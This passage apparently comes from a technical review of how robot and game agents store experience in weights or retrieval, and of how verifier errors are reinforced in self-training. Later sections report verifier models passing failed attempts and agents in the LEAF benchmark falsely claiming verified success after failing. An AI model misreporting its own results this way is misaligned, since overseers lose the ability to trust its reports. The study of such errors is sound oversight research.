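Guo and colleagues trained PEAM on crafting, then gathering, then combat, and found no forgetting when they retested the early craft skills after each stage. This follows from the design, because combat training changes only the combat adapter and leaves the craft adapter and the underlying model unchanged. The test therefore confirms that the software kept the adapters separate.

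That separation is a safety benefit. If the verifier wrongly accepts a fight with a zombie, the error can't alter the weights used to make a pickaxe. Developers can also delete the combat adapter and retrain it without the bad example while the other two stay in use. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses the same principle to remove training data. When separate modules learn from separate data, developers can guarantee that an example's influence is gone.

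This protection does not cover the router, because all categories share it. PEAM's router is trained on the instructions of skills already in the adapters, so it may need retraining as skills accumulate. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) criticises a similar design for language models, in which trained gates choose between adapters, because the gates themselves then need protection against forgetting. If the router sends a crafting task to the combat adapter, the agent cannot use its crafting skill, even though that skill is intact.

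Guo and colleagues do not report their router's accuracy, and results elsewhere vary widely. In *CE^4L* (2026), a benchmark for learning from first-person and third-person video, the best of five alternative routing methods picked the right adapter 98% of the time on a skill task and 51% on a planning task. A router in *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which deals with describing and generating human movement, was right for 76.9% of samples, and the overall system still performed competitively. Routing is probably easier in PEAM because it has only three categories, which are fairly distinct.

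Skills within a category are not isolated from each other. Crafting a table, a furnace and an iron pickaxe all depend on the same 83 million parameters, so learning something wrong about furnaces also changes the weights used to craft pickaxes. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether one craft skill damages another. The 32.4% loss with a single shared adapter shows that such damage can happen between categories, but skills within a category are more alike and might help one another. *MoEC* (2026), another Minecraft agent, divides its experience more finely by adding new expert modules after failures and looking them up by subgoal. Finer division would confine each error to fewer skills, but it would require more modules and create more chances to choose the wrong one.

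Robot studies suggest that developers can prevent forgetting without separate adapters. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) trained VLAs on sequences of simulated tasks. Giving each task its own weights eliminated forgetting, but learning one task did not help with the next. A single shared adapter, trained by reinforcement learning on the robot's own fresh attempts, lost at most one percentage point on earlier tasks and ended with a slightly higher average success rate than separate weights on all three sets of tasks.

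Imitation, which is closer to PEAM's method, gave a different result. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two VLAs that imitated demonstrations of one task after another lost about 70 and 75 percentage points on earlier object-handling tasks. Mixing a fifth of the old data into each new round brought the loss close to zero. Guo and colleagues didn't compare against this remedy, called replay, so their results don't show that isolation is necessary to prevent forgetting. But replay doesn't limit where a bad lesson can spread.

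The same robot study found that a few training steps restored skills that seemed lost. A bad habit that later training appears to have overwritten might therefore still be in the weights and could return.

### A passed test and a lost update

An adapter can pass a test on ready-made programs and still write programs that don't run. This happened during PEAM's development, when Guo and colleagues trained one adapter with the preference loss alone and tested it on tasks it had not seen. Given pairs of ready-made programs, the adapter assigned higher probability to the corrected ones, by a margin of 6.51 in log-probability. But when it had to write programs itself, all 12 lacked the opening and closing code that the bot's parser needs, so the bot could not run any of them.

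Both programs in a pair contain that standard code, so the preference loss does almost nothing to preserve it. With the imitation term added, all 12 programs had the right form and the margin rose to 37.92. The count covers only form, not whether the programs completed their tasks.

An auditor can't tell from a test with two choices what the adapter will do when it can take any action. A kitchen robot's model might always rate a gentle pull above a hard one, then do something different from both at a real drawer. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting results from both two-choice tests and tests where the model acts freely.

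The other problem arose when they merged an adapter into the main model. Merging adds the adapter's changes to the original weights and saves the sum, W₀ + (α/r)BA, so that the software no longer has to handle a separate file. On a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, merging set about 37% of the weight changes smaller than 0.005 to zero. Changes from the imitation loss were affected most, since that loss tends to produce many small ones. The merged model therefore differed from the one they had trained, and no error message revealed it.

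The cause is rounding. Each weight in a compressed model can take only a few values, so a small change may be rounded back to the old value. Guo and colleagues found no such loss in bf16, a 16-bit format with much finer steps, but bf16 can lose small updates too. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged a deliberately small update into a language model with 120 billion weights. Measured by overall size, only 34% of the update survived in bf16, and what survived pointed in a rather different direction from the original. In a release that mixed 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 7% survived, and the 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

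In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 55.6% after an ordinary merge into a 4-bit language model. The model's original weights were already values that the 4-bit format could store exactly, so rounding tended to return the merged weights to those values. Both research groups solve the problem by including the rounding in training, so that developers train the same model they will release.

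These experiments used language models, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot. If a technician tests an adapter before a colleague merges it, the test results no longer apply to the robot in the kitchen. A small correction, such as a gentler pull, is the kind of update that merging might erase. Guo and colleagues avoided this in their final system by keeping the adapters separate and using bf16.

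### The developers' warning

Besides their concern about inspection, Guo and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that mistakes by the verifier "could cause incorrect behaviors to be reinforced". They describe two protections. PEAM requires "environment-side verification" before an attempt can enter the training pool, and it updates only separate adapters. For wider use, they recommend safeguards against unsafe actions as well as the auditing tools and training logs.

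The protection against false successes is less definite than the term "environment-side" suggests. The term implies that the game itself confirms the result, for example by checking that a furnace is in the inventory, but an appendix assigns "fast-path verification" and "outcome judgment" to GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also say that they use Voyager's verifier, which in the original Voyager was a second GPT-4 model that read a description of the game state and decided whether the program had achieved the task. PEAM may combine a game check with a model's judgement, but Guo and colleagues don't explain how. They also don't measure how often such models misjudge an attempt, which matters a great deal here.

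PEAM's main results couldn't reveal a faulty verifier. Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of check for choosing training examples and for counting successes in the final test. If the verifier regularly accepted a half-finished task, PEAM would learn to half-finish it and the success rate would go up. A direct test would be to deliberately label some failures as successes, train an adapter on them and have people check the agent's resulting behavior. Guo and colleagues report no such experiment.

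PEAM makes little progress on auditing tools. A technician can tell from the separate adapters which file to examine, but nobody examined an adapter's contents or tried to trace a bad program back to its training pair. The tests of preference and program format are the closest to an audit, but they check for missing ability rather than hidden faults.

PEAM also has few safeguards on the agent's actions. The parser rejects malformed programs but doesn't check what a well-formed program will do. The fallback to GPT-4o starts only after a failure and can't undo the damage. This is acceptable in a game, but Wang and colleagues say Voyager's approach would need added safety constraints before being used on physical robots.

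PEAM goes furthest on logging. The episodic store keeps attempts with their categories and verdicts, and the pair filter records why it rejected each pair. The paper doesn't describe a record linking each adapter version to the experiences that trained it, although the software would have most of the information needed for one during training. There were only about 32 pairs, so a person could have read them all before training, but Guo and colleagues don't mention anyone doing so.

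## Experiments that put the same experience in weights and in retrieval

Experience in an external store is easier to read, trace and delete than experience in weights. Developers might still prefer training if it made an agent perform much better. PEAM outperforms Voyager, but the two agents use different models as well as different memories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of storing experience in weights. A cleaner test would use the same model and the same experience, and vary only whether the experience is trained into the weights or retrieved from a store.

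*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) came close to putting the same experience in weights and in retrieval, using a simulated robot arm. Tu registered the hypotheses and main statistical tests before training any model, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

### A robot arm with a frozen memory

The arm has to bring its hand within 5 cm of a cube, typically from about 20 cm away. In each round, Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights that handles text and images, examines the scene and writes the coordinates of a point. Control software then moves the hand there. An attempt fails after 40 rounds, or after five rounds in a row without progress.

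Tu first ran this model as a "teacher" with an external memory. After each attempt, the teacher wrote a short lesson. At the start of a new attempt, the software searched for past attempts with similar images and arm positions, and added their lessons, outcomes and opening camera images to the model's input. The teacher succeeded in about 49% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it. Tu then froze the memory, called the buffer, at 547 entries so that later tests could not alter it.

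The teacher's attempts also supplied the training data. Tu trained four "students", each a rank-16 adapter on the same Gemma model. The students first imitated 992 rounds in which the hand had made progress. Tu then trained them on those rounds and 1,799 undesirable ones to make good moves more likely and bad moves less likely. All four learned from the same rounds and differed only in the text they learned to write along with the coordinates.

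Each student then made 100 attempts without the buffer, from the same 100 starting positions. Tu attached the buffer to one student in the original experiment, and to the other three students and the untrained model in October 2026.

| What the student learned to write | Successes in 100 without the buffer | Successes in 100 with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and coordinates | 15 | 49 |
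| Lesson and coordinates | 19 | 55 |
| Lesson, reasoning and coordinates | 26 | 53 |
| Nothing (untrained model) | 22, from other starting positions | 48 |

The main registered test was whether a student that had learned the lessons and the reasoning would beat one that had learned only coordinates. The first scored 26 and the second 25, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.87). Tu then withdrew the claim that training had moved the benefit of the memory into the weights, as the plan required.

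Attaching the buffer had a far larger effect. With the same weights, the student that wrote reasoning and coordinates went from 15 successes to 49. Tu had not registered this comparison as a main test, but a 34-point gain would almost never arise by chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷). The registered test compared this student, with its buffer, to the student trained on lessons and reasoning, and the scores were 49 and 26 (p = 0.0008). The 34-point gain may slightly overstate the usual benefit, because this student had the lowest score without the buffer. The other three students gained 27 to 36 points.

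Tu had predicted that the untrained model would do worse with the buffer than a trained student would, but it scored 48 to the student's 49. The margin of error is wide enough that training could still have added up to about 15 points. The outcome is close to ideal for an auditor, because everything the agent had learned about the task was in 547 readable entries. Retrieval did lengthen each round from 11.2 to 13.7 seconds on the same hardware. A smaller trained model could widen that gap, but Tu didn't test one.

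### The average correction and the one for the situation

Tu looked for an explanation in the first move of each attempt. The teacher placed its first target an average of 10.6 cm to one side of the hand's starting position without memory, and 7.1 cm with it. All four students were close to the lower figure, at 7.1 to 8.2 cm, including the one that had never seen the text of the lessons. They had all imitated moves that the teacher had already corrected using its memory.

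With the buffer attached, the average first move fell to 3.2 cm and the moves varied more between attempts, with a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, compared with 3.6 to 4.6 cm for the students alone. Tu interprets this to mean that training transferred the average correction, while retrieval supplied the correction for the specific situation.

The difference matters when different situations need opposite corrections. Suppose half the drawers in a kitchen open best when gripped 4 cm left of the handle's middle, and the other half when gripped 4 cm right of it. A robot that learns only the average will grip every handle in the middle, which suits none of them, while one that retrieves an entry about a similar drawer can grip each handle in the right place.

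Greater variation is weak evidence by itself, because a model that moved at random would vary too. Tu therefore also measured the correlation between the first move and the correction each attempt needed, and the results support Tu's reading more directly. With the buffer, the correlation was positive for the untrained model and all four students, between 0.29 and 0.49. Without the buffer, it was slightly negative for every student, between −0.30 and −0.16.

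This result doesn't show that weights can hold only averages. The student receives a camera image, so its weights could in principle encode a different response to every scene, and a VLA must be able to do this to be useful. Tu accepts that more data, a larger adapter or another training method might transfer the situational part. By the third round, the students' moves had begun to resemble those made with the buffer, with correlations of up to 0.40, though some of that resemblance could arise because both sets of moves were toward the same cube.

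### How much rests on one reaching task

The main test could easily have missed a real benefit from training. With 100 attempts per student and success near 25%, a difference had to reach

2.33 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.142

or 14.2 points, to count as significant. Tu had wanted to detect 10 points, and the test had only about a one-in-four chance of doing so. The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from −11 to +13 points.

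The coordinates-only control had trained on memory-guided moves, so comparing the other students with it shows whether lesson text and reasoning add anything to imitation, but not what imitation itself achieved. The nearest comparison for that is the untrained model's 22 successes, which came from different starting positions.

The two routes also carried somewhat different material. Retrieval supplied lessons with images from past attempts, whereas the students learned a text summary of the lessons. Tu did not separate the effect of the images from that of the text, so much of the buffer's advantage may come from the images.

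A harder reaching task gave a much smaller effect. Attaching a buffer raised success from 14 to 20 attempts in 100, which is not significant (p = 0.26). This buffer held only 100 entries, and the software retrieved from it once, at the start. The attempts that succeeded only with retrieval were mostly ones in which the hand began fairly close to its goal, at 13.9 cm on average, compared with 21.6 cm for attempts that failed with or without it. The movement data also looked different from those on the easier task. The student had learned only about 28% of the teacher's average first move, and the registered test found no increase in variation with retrieval. Tu didn't repeat the comparison between students on this task.

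Tu tried to extend the method to grasping, pushing and turning a knob, but the teacher never succeeded at any of these tasks, so there was no useful experience to store. The results therefore cover only reaching towards a point, not tasks that depend on contact and force, such as opening a drawer.

### When the weights do as well or better

Outside robotics, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, tested software agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. They split the agents' experience into four kinds and tried each both in the weights and as notes in the model's input. The four kinds were locators, which record where a button sits on a screen; procedures, which are short runs of taps; state facts, which are conditions that must hold before an action works; and lessons, which pair an action that failed with one that later succeeded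 in the same place.

| Kind of item | Recurrence (r) | Dependence on state (κ) | Success with weights minus success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 points |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 points |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 points |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 points |

Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app where the item comes up again. Dependence on state is

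κ = 1 − a_R / a_E

where a_E is how often an item calls for the same action in two nearly identical states, and a_R is how often it does so in two loosely similar ones. If those rates are 90% and 45%, κ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues can measure both properties before training anything. Their fitted rule sends an item to the weights when 11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28 is above zero.

When they fitted the rule without the model under test, it correctly predicted the better place to store the item in all 24 combinations of item, model and test environment. There are only four kinds of item, and each has similar values of r and κ for every model, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In a harder test, they split the lessons and the state facts by how often each item recurred. In all 12 cases, the more frequent half did better in the weights and the rarer half did better as notes.

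On the main set of phone tasks, storing all experience in weights worked about as well as storing it all in notes. Average success rose from 19% to about 28% with weights and 29% with notes, and to 33% when the rule was used to split experience between them. A developer who kept all experience in readable notes would have lost about five points compared with the best split, and nothing compared with training on everything.

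State dependence resembles Tu's distinction between average and situational corrections, but the two studies disagree about lessons. Tu suggests that Wu and colleagues' lessons may have been general rules, which would suit the weights. Wu and colleagues' measurements don't fit this explanation well, since lessons depended on state almost as much as state facts did. Lessons stood out because they recurred most often. The lessons in the two studies also differed in form, and the advantage for weights was unclear in half of the tests.

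*Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* also gives a reason to be careful about combining the two memories. Before training, adding a note changed the agent's next action in 42% of the steps tested. After training on the same items, this fell to 16% for locators and 22% for procedures. If a robot keeps its drawer note after developers have trained the same lesson into its weights, a technician who removes the note and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the lesson has no influence.

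Notes worked poorly at correcting outdated habits. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of some apps, then supplied notes about a newer version. The notes alone raised success by 3.3 points, and the old training alone lowered it by 8.4. Agents with both did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than agents with only the notes. At steps where the note and the old training conflicted, agents followed the note 52% of the time for items that recurred rarely and 43% for items that recurred often. For the frequent items, they followed neither in 36% of cases. So a note reading "stop if the drawer resists" may not correct a robot that was trained to keep pulling.

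Two studies favour weights on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, began with a written summary of experience from past games. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and trained another copy, which couldn't see it, to match the frozen copy's word probabilities and internal states on successful attempts. They measured the result as a consolidation rate:

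(success after training − original success) / (success with the summary − original success)

A rate of 100% means the trained model did as well without the summary as the original did with it. In 134 new games, the rates were 97% to 101% for one model, 101% to 104% for another and 128% to 133% for a third. The training method transfers more than imitation does, because word probabilities also contain information about actions the model almost took. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the trained models learned from whole successful attempts and the original model was given only the summary.

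The method was less reliable on simulated customer service. The summary raised one model's success rate from 60.3% to 64.7%. Training brought it to 62.0% with one version of the method and lowered it to 56.3% with the other.

In *ReTTT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write lessons during a game and either read them back as text or train on them immediately. The agent succeeded in 53.6% of games with text and 63.6% with training, compared with 47.1% for the original model. Much of training's lead over text came from a change in the lessons, because the trained model also wrote the later ones. When the original model wrote all the lessons, training reached 56.4%, only four more successful games out of 140 than text. The software also discarded the adapter after every game, so no bad habit could carry over to the next one.

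### Why PEAM and Tu point in different directions

PEAM scored higher than an agent with external memory (23 successes to 18), while Tu found a large advantage for external memory. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A furnace needs the same ingredients in every Minecraft world, so a program that worked once will often work again. In Tu's task, the right move varies between attempts because it depends on where the cube is.

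PEAM may also have repeated a small pool of programs dozens of times, whereas Tu's students went through 992 separate moves once in each stage of training. When Wu and colleagues copied each training example for procedures eight times, the disadvantage of weights fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. Repetition could have helped PEAM in the same way.

The two experiments also used different measures of success. Tu's simulator measured the distance between hand and cube, whereas PEAM's score depended at least partly on a language model's judgement.

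The studies differ most in what they trained and compared. Nobody ran PEAM's small model with Voyager's library of programs and without the adapters. Tu switched the buffer on and off while keeping the same weights, so the cause of the difference in success is much clearer. Tu's study is therefore better evidence about where to keep experience, but it tested a much simpler skill.

### Asking an agent what it has learned

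In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a case where training improved what an agent did, but inspecting the agent by asking it what it knew would have failed. They generated text adventure games with invented objects, recipes and rules, so that an agent had to learn them by playing. After 500 steps, the agent took one multiple-choice quiz about the game's world and another about its own past actions.

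In one game, all the agents below used the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. Before playing, it answered 9.1% of the questions about the world correctly.

| Memory | Quest stages completed, of 17 | World quiz after playing | Quiz on its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, plus recent steps in the input | 7 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Recent steps in the input only | 6 | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Retrieval | 1 | 33.6% | 30.4% |
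| Training only | 0 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Whole history in the input | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The agent trained on its experience completed the most stages, but it scored lower on a quiz about its world than it had before it started. The retrieval agent had the best quiz scores but completed only one stage. These are single runs, and the trained agent completed only one more stage than an agent given just its recent steps. The retrieval agent lacked those recent steps, so its result is not a fair measure of retrieval. In a harder game, where both kinds of agent had their recent steps, each completed one stage, and the trained agent scored 10.4% on the quiz, compared with 45.2% for the retrieval agent.

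Zhang and colleagues suspect that training damaged the model's general command of language. The low scores fit this, since random guessing would beat 3.6% on any quiz with fewer than 27 options per question. The agent with its whole history in the input scored zero even though that history contained the answers, which shows that the quizzes also measure whether a model can still answer questions at all. In their main experiment, agents with fixed weights tended to score higher on the quizzes when they got further in the game, but training removed this relationship.

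The same could happen in the kitchen, because imitation training rewards the robot for producing the recorded movement but not for describing it correctly. If a technician asks how it opens the second drawer, the robot may describe its old grip, or give no sensible answer, and then pull from the middle. A wrong answer wouldn't have to be deceptive. Training the robot to state its lessons might not help. Tu's students that wrote out lessons performed no better, and Tu suspects, but hasn't tested, that this text had no influence on their movements.

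Questions therefore can't replace tests in which the agent opens real drawers, but they can still warn of damage from training. One of the models in the *Cortex* tests recovered all of the gain on household tasks but kept only 23% of its earlier performance on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. This loss didn't show in its success rate in the household games, but a short quiz before and after training would have exposed it.

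## How failed attempts pass as successes and are reinforced

Tu's simulator could measure whether the hand had reached the cube. A kitchen robot usually has no such measurement, so its verifier often has to judge success from camera images. If the verifier accepts a failed attempt, training reinforces the failed actions as if they had worked.

An agent that trains on its own attempts repeats five steps:

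1. The agent attempts a task, and its software records the trajectory.
2. A verifier labels the trajectory a success or a failure.
3. The software selects trajectories for training, usually those labelled as successes.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the selected movements more likely.
5. The agent makes new attempts with the new weights.

PEAM follows the same cycle. If the verifier in step 2 labels the pull that bent the drawer runner a success, no later step checks that label against the actual drawer. The harm depends on how often the verifier is wrong and whether it keeps misjudging the same kind of attempt.

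### How often a model misjudges an attempt

Developers increasingly use vision-language models as verifiers. These models take images and text and answer in text, so one model can judge many tasks without special sensors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each model received the instruction and the recording, and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the others, people staged the mistake or edited a successful recording.

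The score is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of successes passed + share of failures rejected)

A coin toss scores 0.5 on average, and so does a model that answers "success" every time.

| Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 (31B) | Average of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tasks with staged errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Mixed tasks, with a person steering the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
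| Assembly on a task board, with a person steering | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Average over all sources with both outcomes | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but poorly when the outcome depended on contact, such as when a peg stopped just short of its proper depth. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly in the main test. Cropping the recordings to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by only about two points. Blacking out everything outside that region raised Gemma's assembly score to 0.65, the best assembly result in any of the tests. Four of the sources had also recorded forces or sound, which might settle cases that depend on contact, but the models received only images and the instruction.

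Five of the 13 models were trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five scored slightly or clearly below the general models they started from. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. On a balanced set from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Four fifths of the attempts in the original test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored about 80%.

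A verifier that rejects a real success deprives the robot of a good example, while accepting a failure gives it a bad one. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. One passage about a failed attempt to stack objects ends: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, yet Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside it.

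This evidence is informal because the researchers inspected only a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and followed no fixed protocol. RoboFAC-7B and one other specialist model lean heavily in the opposite direction. The researchers did measure the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so its errors did not come from reasoning less about hard cases. The comparison can't show that extra reasoning is useless, because hard cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

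Other robot projects have also mistaken failures for successes. In *VLAW* (2026), a small vision-language model selected trajectories for training a vision-language-action model, and it accepted too many failures when it had to answer yes or no. The developers then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false successes among 40 hand-labelled trajectories. A stricter threshold may also discard real successes, and it still accepts failures that the model confidently rates as successes.

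*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, scoring a failure too high and a success too low. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. The paper warns that scores like the first can reinforce the wrong behaviour during training.

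*FailBench* did not include the leading models of late 2026. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models newer than Gemini 3 Flash on 100 pairs of images, taken before and after a robot's attempt. GPT-5.6 Terra's judgments matched the human labels on all 100 pairs, and those of the other four, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched on 95 to 98. A perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The tasks had visible outcomes, such as a cube in a bowl or a mug on a stand, so the test doesn't show whether newer models judge contact any better.

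### Mistakes that training dilutes

*FailBench* does not report separately how many successes and failures its best model passed, but the model's balanced accuracy was 0.77. A verifier with the same balanced accuracy could pass 90% of successes and 36% of failures. If 30 of a robot's 100 attempts really succeeded, this verifier would accept 27 successes and about 25 failures, so 48% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

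More generally, let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the verifier passes, and b the share of failures that it passes. False successes then make up

(1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b)

of the accepted attempts. With the same verifier, this comes to 15% for a task at which the robot already succeeds 70% of the time, and 78% for a task at which it succeeds 10% of the time. The long kitchen tasks in *SEES* had success rates of 10% or less, so a model with this accuracy would have been a poor filter there.

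Even so, the filter helps. If training makes the robot reproduce the accepted mix of successes and failures exactly, its success rate rises from 30% to 52%. Two more rounds with the same verifier raise it to 73% and then 87%, because each round multiplies the ratio of failures to successes by b/a, which is 0.4 here. When the verifier is equally likely to accept any failure, its mistakes slow learning, but repeated selection still removes most of the failures.

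### Mistakes that training selects

That result holds only if every failure is equally likely to pass as a success. In practice, a failure is harder to spot when the drawer looks open but has a bent runner than when it stays shut.

Suppose instead that 30% of the robot's attempts succeed, 60% fail visibly and 10% fail in a hidden way. Suppose also that the verifier passes 90% of the successes, 10% of the visible failures and 95% of the hidden ones. Hidden failures could pass slightly more often than successes if, for example, a violent pull leaves the drawer further open than a careful one. The robot again copies the accepted mix after each round.

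| Rounds of training | Real success | Visible failure | Hidden failure | Success reported by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 0.2% | 28.1% | 91.2% |

After three rounds, the failures that the verifier detects have almost disappeared, but the failures it misses have nearly tripled. The reported success rate is 91%, while the true rate is 72%. From the next round on, the true rate falls as the reported rate keeps rising. After 21 rounds, the reported rate is 93%, but undetected failures outnumber real successes.

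Each round again multiplies the number of failures per success by the ratio of their pass rates. For visible failures, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the number per success falls to a ninth. For hidden failures, it is 0.95/0.9, so the number per success rises by about 6%. If hidden failures and successes passed equally often, there would always be one hidden failure for every three successes.

This second verifier initially has a higher balanced accuracy, the measure used by *FailBench*, than the first (0.84 against 0.77). Yet after three rounds of training with it, the robot's true success rate is 72%, compared with 87% with the first. Developers can't detect this problem from an average over all failures. They need the pass rate for each kind of failure, including kinds that nobody has yet noticed.

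Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because it doesn't reproduce the mix of accepted attempts perfectly, developers often keep human demonstrations in the data, and new attempts may fail in new ways. But the general pattern holds as long as the verifier repeatedly passes one kind of failure and training makes accepted behaviour more common.

A second verifier can help if it makes different mistakes. In *FailBench*, both models in a pair misjudged, on average, only 28% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. But a majority vote among the three strongest models scored just 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in that comparison. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55. All the models misjudged the same 59 attempts, excluding the two specialists that called nearly everything a failure.

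*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines robots in which a planning model gives a VLA one short command at a time. A verifier checks whether the VLA has finished, and the planner then issues the next command. In simulation, the researchers made the verifier report false successes or false failures with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. They did not use these corrupted signals for training.

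At a 10% error rate, performance improved slightly. At higher rates, false successes hurt performance much more than false failures, probably because a single false success makes the planner move on with the step unfinished, while a false failure usually gets checked again a moment later. These errors were independent of each other, but a real verifier may repeat its mistake at every check of the same scene.

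The experiment measured how robots with fixed weights carried out tasks. A robot that tolerates errors in 10% of verdicts during a task might still pick up a bad habit from training on those verdicts, particularly if the errors are always on the same kind of failure.

### Verdicts in working systems

*π*0.6*, the VLA that practised making espresso and folding laundry, depends on a success label for every attempt. Amin and colleagues describe the feedback as coming from people, who should catch many failures that a model would miss. Their method turns each label into a reward r_t at every step t of an attempt that ends at step T:

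- r_t = −1 at each step before the last
- r_T = 0 if the label is "success"
- r_T = −C_fail, a large penalty, if the label is "failure"

Faster successful attempts therefore score higher. Suppose a careful pull opens the drawer in 100 steps, and a violent one bends the runner in 60. If the violent pull is correctly labeled a failure, it receives the large penalty. If someone labels it a success, it scores −60, which is better than the careful pull's −100.

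A second model, the value function, learns to predict these scores, and its predictions are used to estimate whether each action improved the expected score. During training, the VLA receives the text "Advantage: positive" with actions that did well enough and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. When the robot works, the VLA receives the positive text so that it produces the kind of actions labelled positive in training. Failures stay in the data as examples of what to avoid. A failure recorded as a success would no longer serve that purpose, and its actions could be labelled positive and reinforced.

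The method also marks every human correction as positive because it assumes that experts always provide good corrections. Training on labelled attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains depend on labels that capture what people care about. In one laundry test, meant to remove an unwanted folding habit, a folded T-shirt counts as a success only if the collar faces up. A looser rule would have labelled the unwanted folds as successes.

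Fang and colleagues instead used a model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In their system, FIND, a real robot arm practises eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that one task can start where another ends. GPT-5.6 Terra compares images from before and after each attempt, and its yes or no becomes the reward. Training leaves the VLA's weights frozen and changes a smaller network that adds corrections to the VLA's movements.

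In FIND, people independently judged 20 attempts per task at each checkpoint in each of five training runs. By their count, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. The model's own verdicts during practice gave a final figure of 70.4%. There was no gap like the one in the worked example with hidden failures, where the verifier's figure ended up 19 points above the true one. This is good evidence that training on a model's verdicts can work when outcomes are easy to see. It doesn't show that every verdict was right, because the two figures come from different attempts and false successes can cancel out false failures. The human judges, watching from outside, might also have missed hidden damage such as a bent runner.

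FIND uses the same verdicts to decide what to practise. The weight of a task in the random choice is

w = max(ε, 1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the reported success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. A task with a reported rate of 50% has a weight of 0.5, while one with a reported rate of 95% has a weight of 0.05, provided ε is no larger. If many of those reported successes were false, the robot would rarely practise the task that most needed attention. Fewer attempts would at least mean fewer bad examples.

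As another safeguard, FIND applies the trained correction only when a value estimate predicts that it will work better than the original movement. This noticeably improved learning. But the estimate is trained on the same verifier's verdicts, so it offers little protection against a failure that the verifier consistently passes.

### Asking the robot whether it succeeded

An agent could also act as its own verifier, since it has observed the whole attempt. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with AI agents controlling a simulated robot arm. Its 40 tasks contain hidden obstacles that defeat the obvious approach, such as a lock that opens only counterclockwise. To end an attempt, the agent must state whether it completed the task, and the simulator separately checks the result. The two most successful agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 50.0% and 47.5% of the trials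 on the first attempt.

In two tasks where failure is hard to see, agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. One of these tasks is to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gripper kept stopping early, mistook the lid for the floor of the box and released the cubes. It then reported that it had verified their position, but both cubes were on the lid.

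In 69% of their false claims, the two leading agents had noted something odd in their reasoning logs and explained it away. They had looked at the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false claims. Telling Opus to check every condition raised its success on these tasks from 0% to 13%, while telling it the hidden cause raised success to 88%. Opus could do the task, but it based its checks on the same wrong idea as its movements.

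The 85% figure comes from tasks designed to be deceptive. Across all 40 tasks, another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had a false-claim rate of 22%. Instructions that included making small test movements and looking again after each release lowered the rate to 14%.

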